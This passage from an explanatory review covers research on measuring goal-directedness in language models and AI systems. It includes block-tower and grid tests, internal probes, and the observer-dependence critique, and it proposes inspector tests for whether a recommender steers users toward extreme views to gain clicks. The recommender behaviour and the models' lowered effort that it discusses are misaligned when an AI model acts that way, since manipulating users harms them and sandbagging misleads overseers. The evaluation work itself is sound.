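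R is the return on the task, and the researchers estimate R_able by testing the model on each part of the task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random choices give an average tower height of 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it can, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

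Most of the models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. These are models from early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

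Everitt and colleagues measure effort towards a goal given in the prompt. A perfect instruction follower could therefore score 1, and a goal that a model acquired in training could lower its score by competing with the task. One result does bear on consequences. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made it do worse. That resembles a cut-off, but "why bother" also hints that the model should make less effort. A neutral statement that someone will discard the answer would be a better test.

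### Looking inside as well

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internal activity. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on navigating to a goal square in a series of grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid didn't affect its performance, but it made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids.

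Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always picked up the key. When there was no door, it did so only 17% of the time, so its behaviour depended strongly on whether the key was useful. However, 75% of its mistakes in the grids without a door were moves towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Because the routes were the same length, an old association between keys and progress could have decided the choice. Placing the key slightly off the shortest route would show how far out of its way the model would go to collect it.

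The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The reconstructions were blurred but put the model and the goal roughly in the right places. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so even random moves would be correct in an inaccurate reconstruction fairly often. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructions.

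To test whether the model uses its internal map, researchers edited its activity to represent the goal or the model in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they edited every layer at once. The internal evidence therefore supports the behavioural tests but can't replace them, since information in a network's activity may have little effect on its choices.

### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

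In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model chosen by the observer fits the system.

In one example, a mouse moves around a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so the mouse's movements can't reveal whether it is looking for some. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is zero whatever the mouse does, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. A more natural reading is that the grid provides no evidence either way. Getting evidence would require an intervention, such as putting cheese in the grid.

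Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Experiments can distinguish these goals whenever they would lead to different actions. The experimenters could feed the mouse first, or put a different cheese in the same place. Falsifying the assistant's ratings similarly helps distinguish a system that seeks high ratings from one that seeks satisfied customers. But some goals will lead to the same actions in every situation the inspectors can create, and then the choice between them is up to the observer. Such goals could still lead to different behaviour in a situation nobody tested.

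Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations become unmanageable when two mice have to anticipate each other. Inspectors can avoid that problem by scripting one mouse and watching how the other responds. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This negative result is weaker than it looks, because reordering a network's units changes the arrangement of its weights without changing what it computes, which makes raw weights an especially hard place to look for a goal.

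Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer chooses the variables, just as the modeller chooses whether to include a frozen model's log in the causal graph. Once the inspectors have chosen them, though, the results don't depend on the inspectors' point of view, including whether the share of vouchers falls from 90% to 20% after a reversal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations as conditions change, which is close to the study of the shop's assistant. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to call the result a measurement of goals.

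### When a system adapts to how it influences people

Finding that a system adapts to consequences can change conclusions about its incentives. Researchers often study incentives by drawing a causal graph and looking for variables that a system could control to increase its utility. Kenton and colleagues use a content recommender to show how this method can go wrong. A recommender rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict.

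In 2021, Tom Everitt and others proposed a safeguard that rewards the recommender for predicted clicks, using a model of the person's opinions before the recommendation. In the graph of this design, the recommendation D affects the person's later opinions H₂, but no arrow runs from H₂ to the utility U. The recommender therefore appears to have no incentive to change the person's opinions.

The graph leaves out where the predictions come from. Developers usually train a model of users on past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the past clicks would be different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. In the mechanised graph, this gives the path

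H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃.

Kenton and colleagues interpret the path as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its recommendations change them. They conclude that one can trust an incentive analysis based on an ordinary graph only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

Inspectors could use two simulated populations to test whether a recommender shifts users' opinions to gain clicks. New users click on extreme posts equally often in both populations. In the first, seeing these posts makes users more extreme and more likely to click later, while in the second, users' opinions never change. The recommender gets a log of earlier users from the population it is serving. If it shows extreme posts to new users more often in the first population than in the second, that is evidence of directed influence, because those users' opinions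 haven't changed yet and their immediate clicks are the same.

Looking at new users is important because a recommender that only follows current clicks would also show more extreme posts to users who had already become extreme. It would be responding to the change in them without having aimed at it, though the harm might be just as great. The inspectors can also tell the recommender that each user will see only one post. Changing that user's opinions then brings no later clicks, so a recommender that was changing opinions to get those clicks should stop.

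A positive result would show that changing opinions is useful to the recommender, not that it values extreme opinions for their own sake. It would still contradict the conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence people. Retraining the user model is one way this incentive can affect a frozen recommender's policy, but a log of clicks in the recommender's context could have the same effect without retraining. An incentive analysis that was correct at release may therefore become wrong when the developers give the product a memory.
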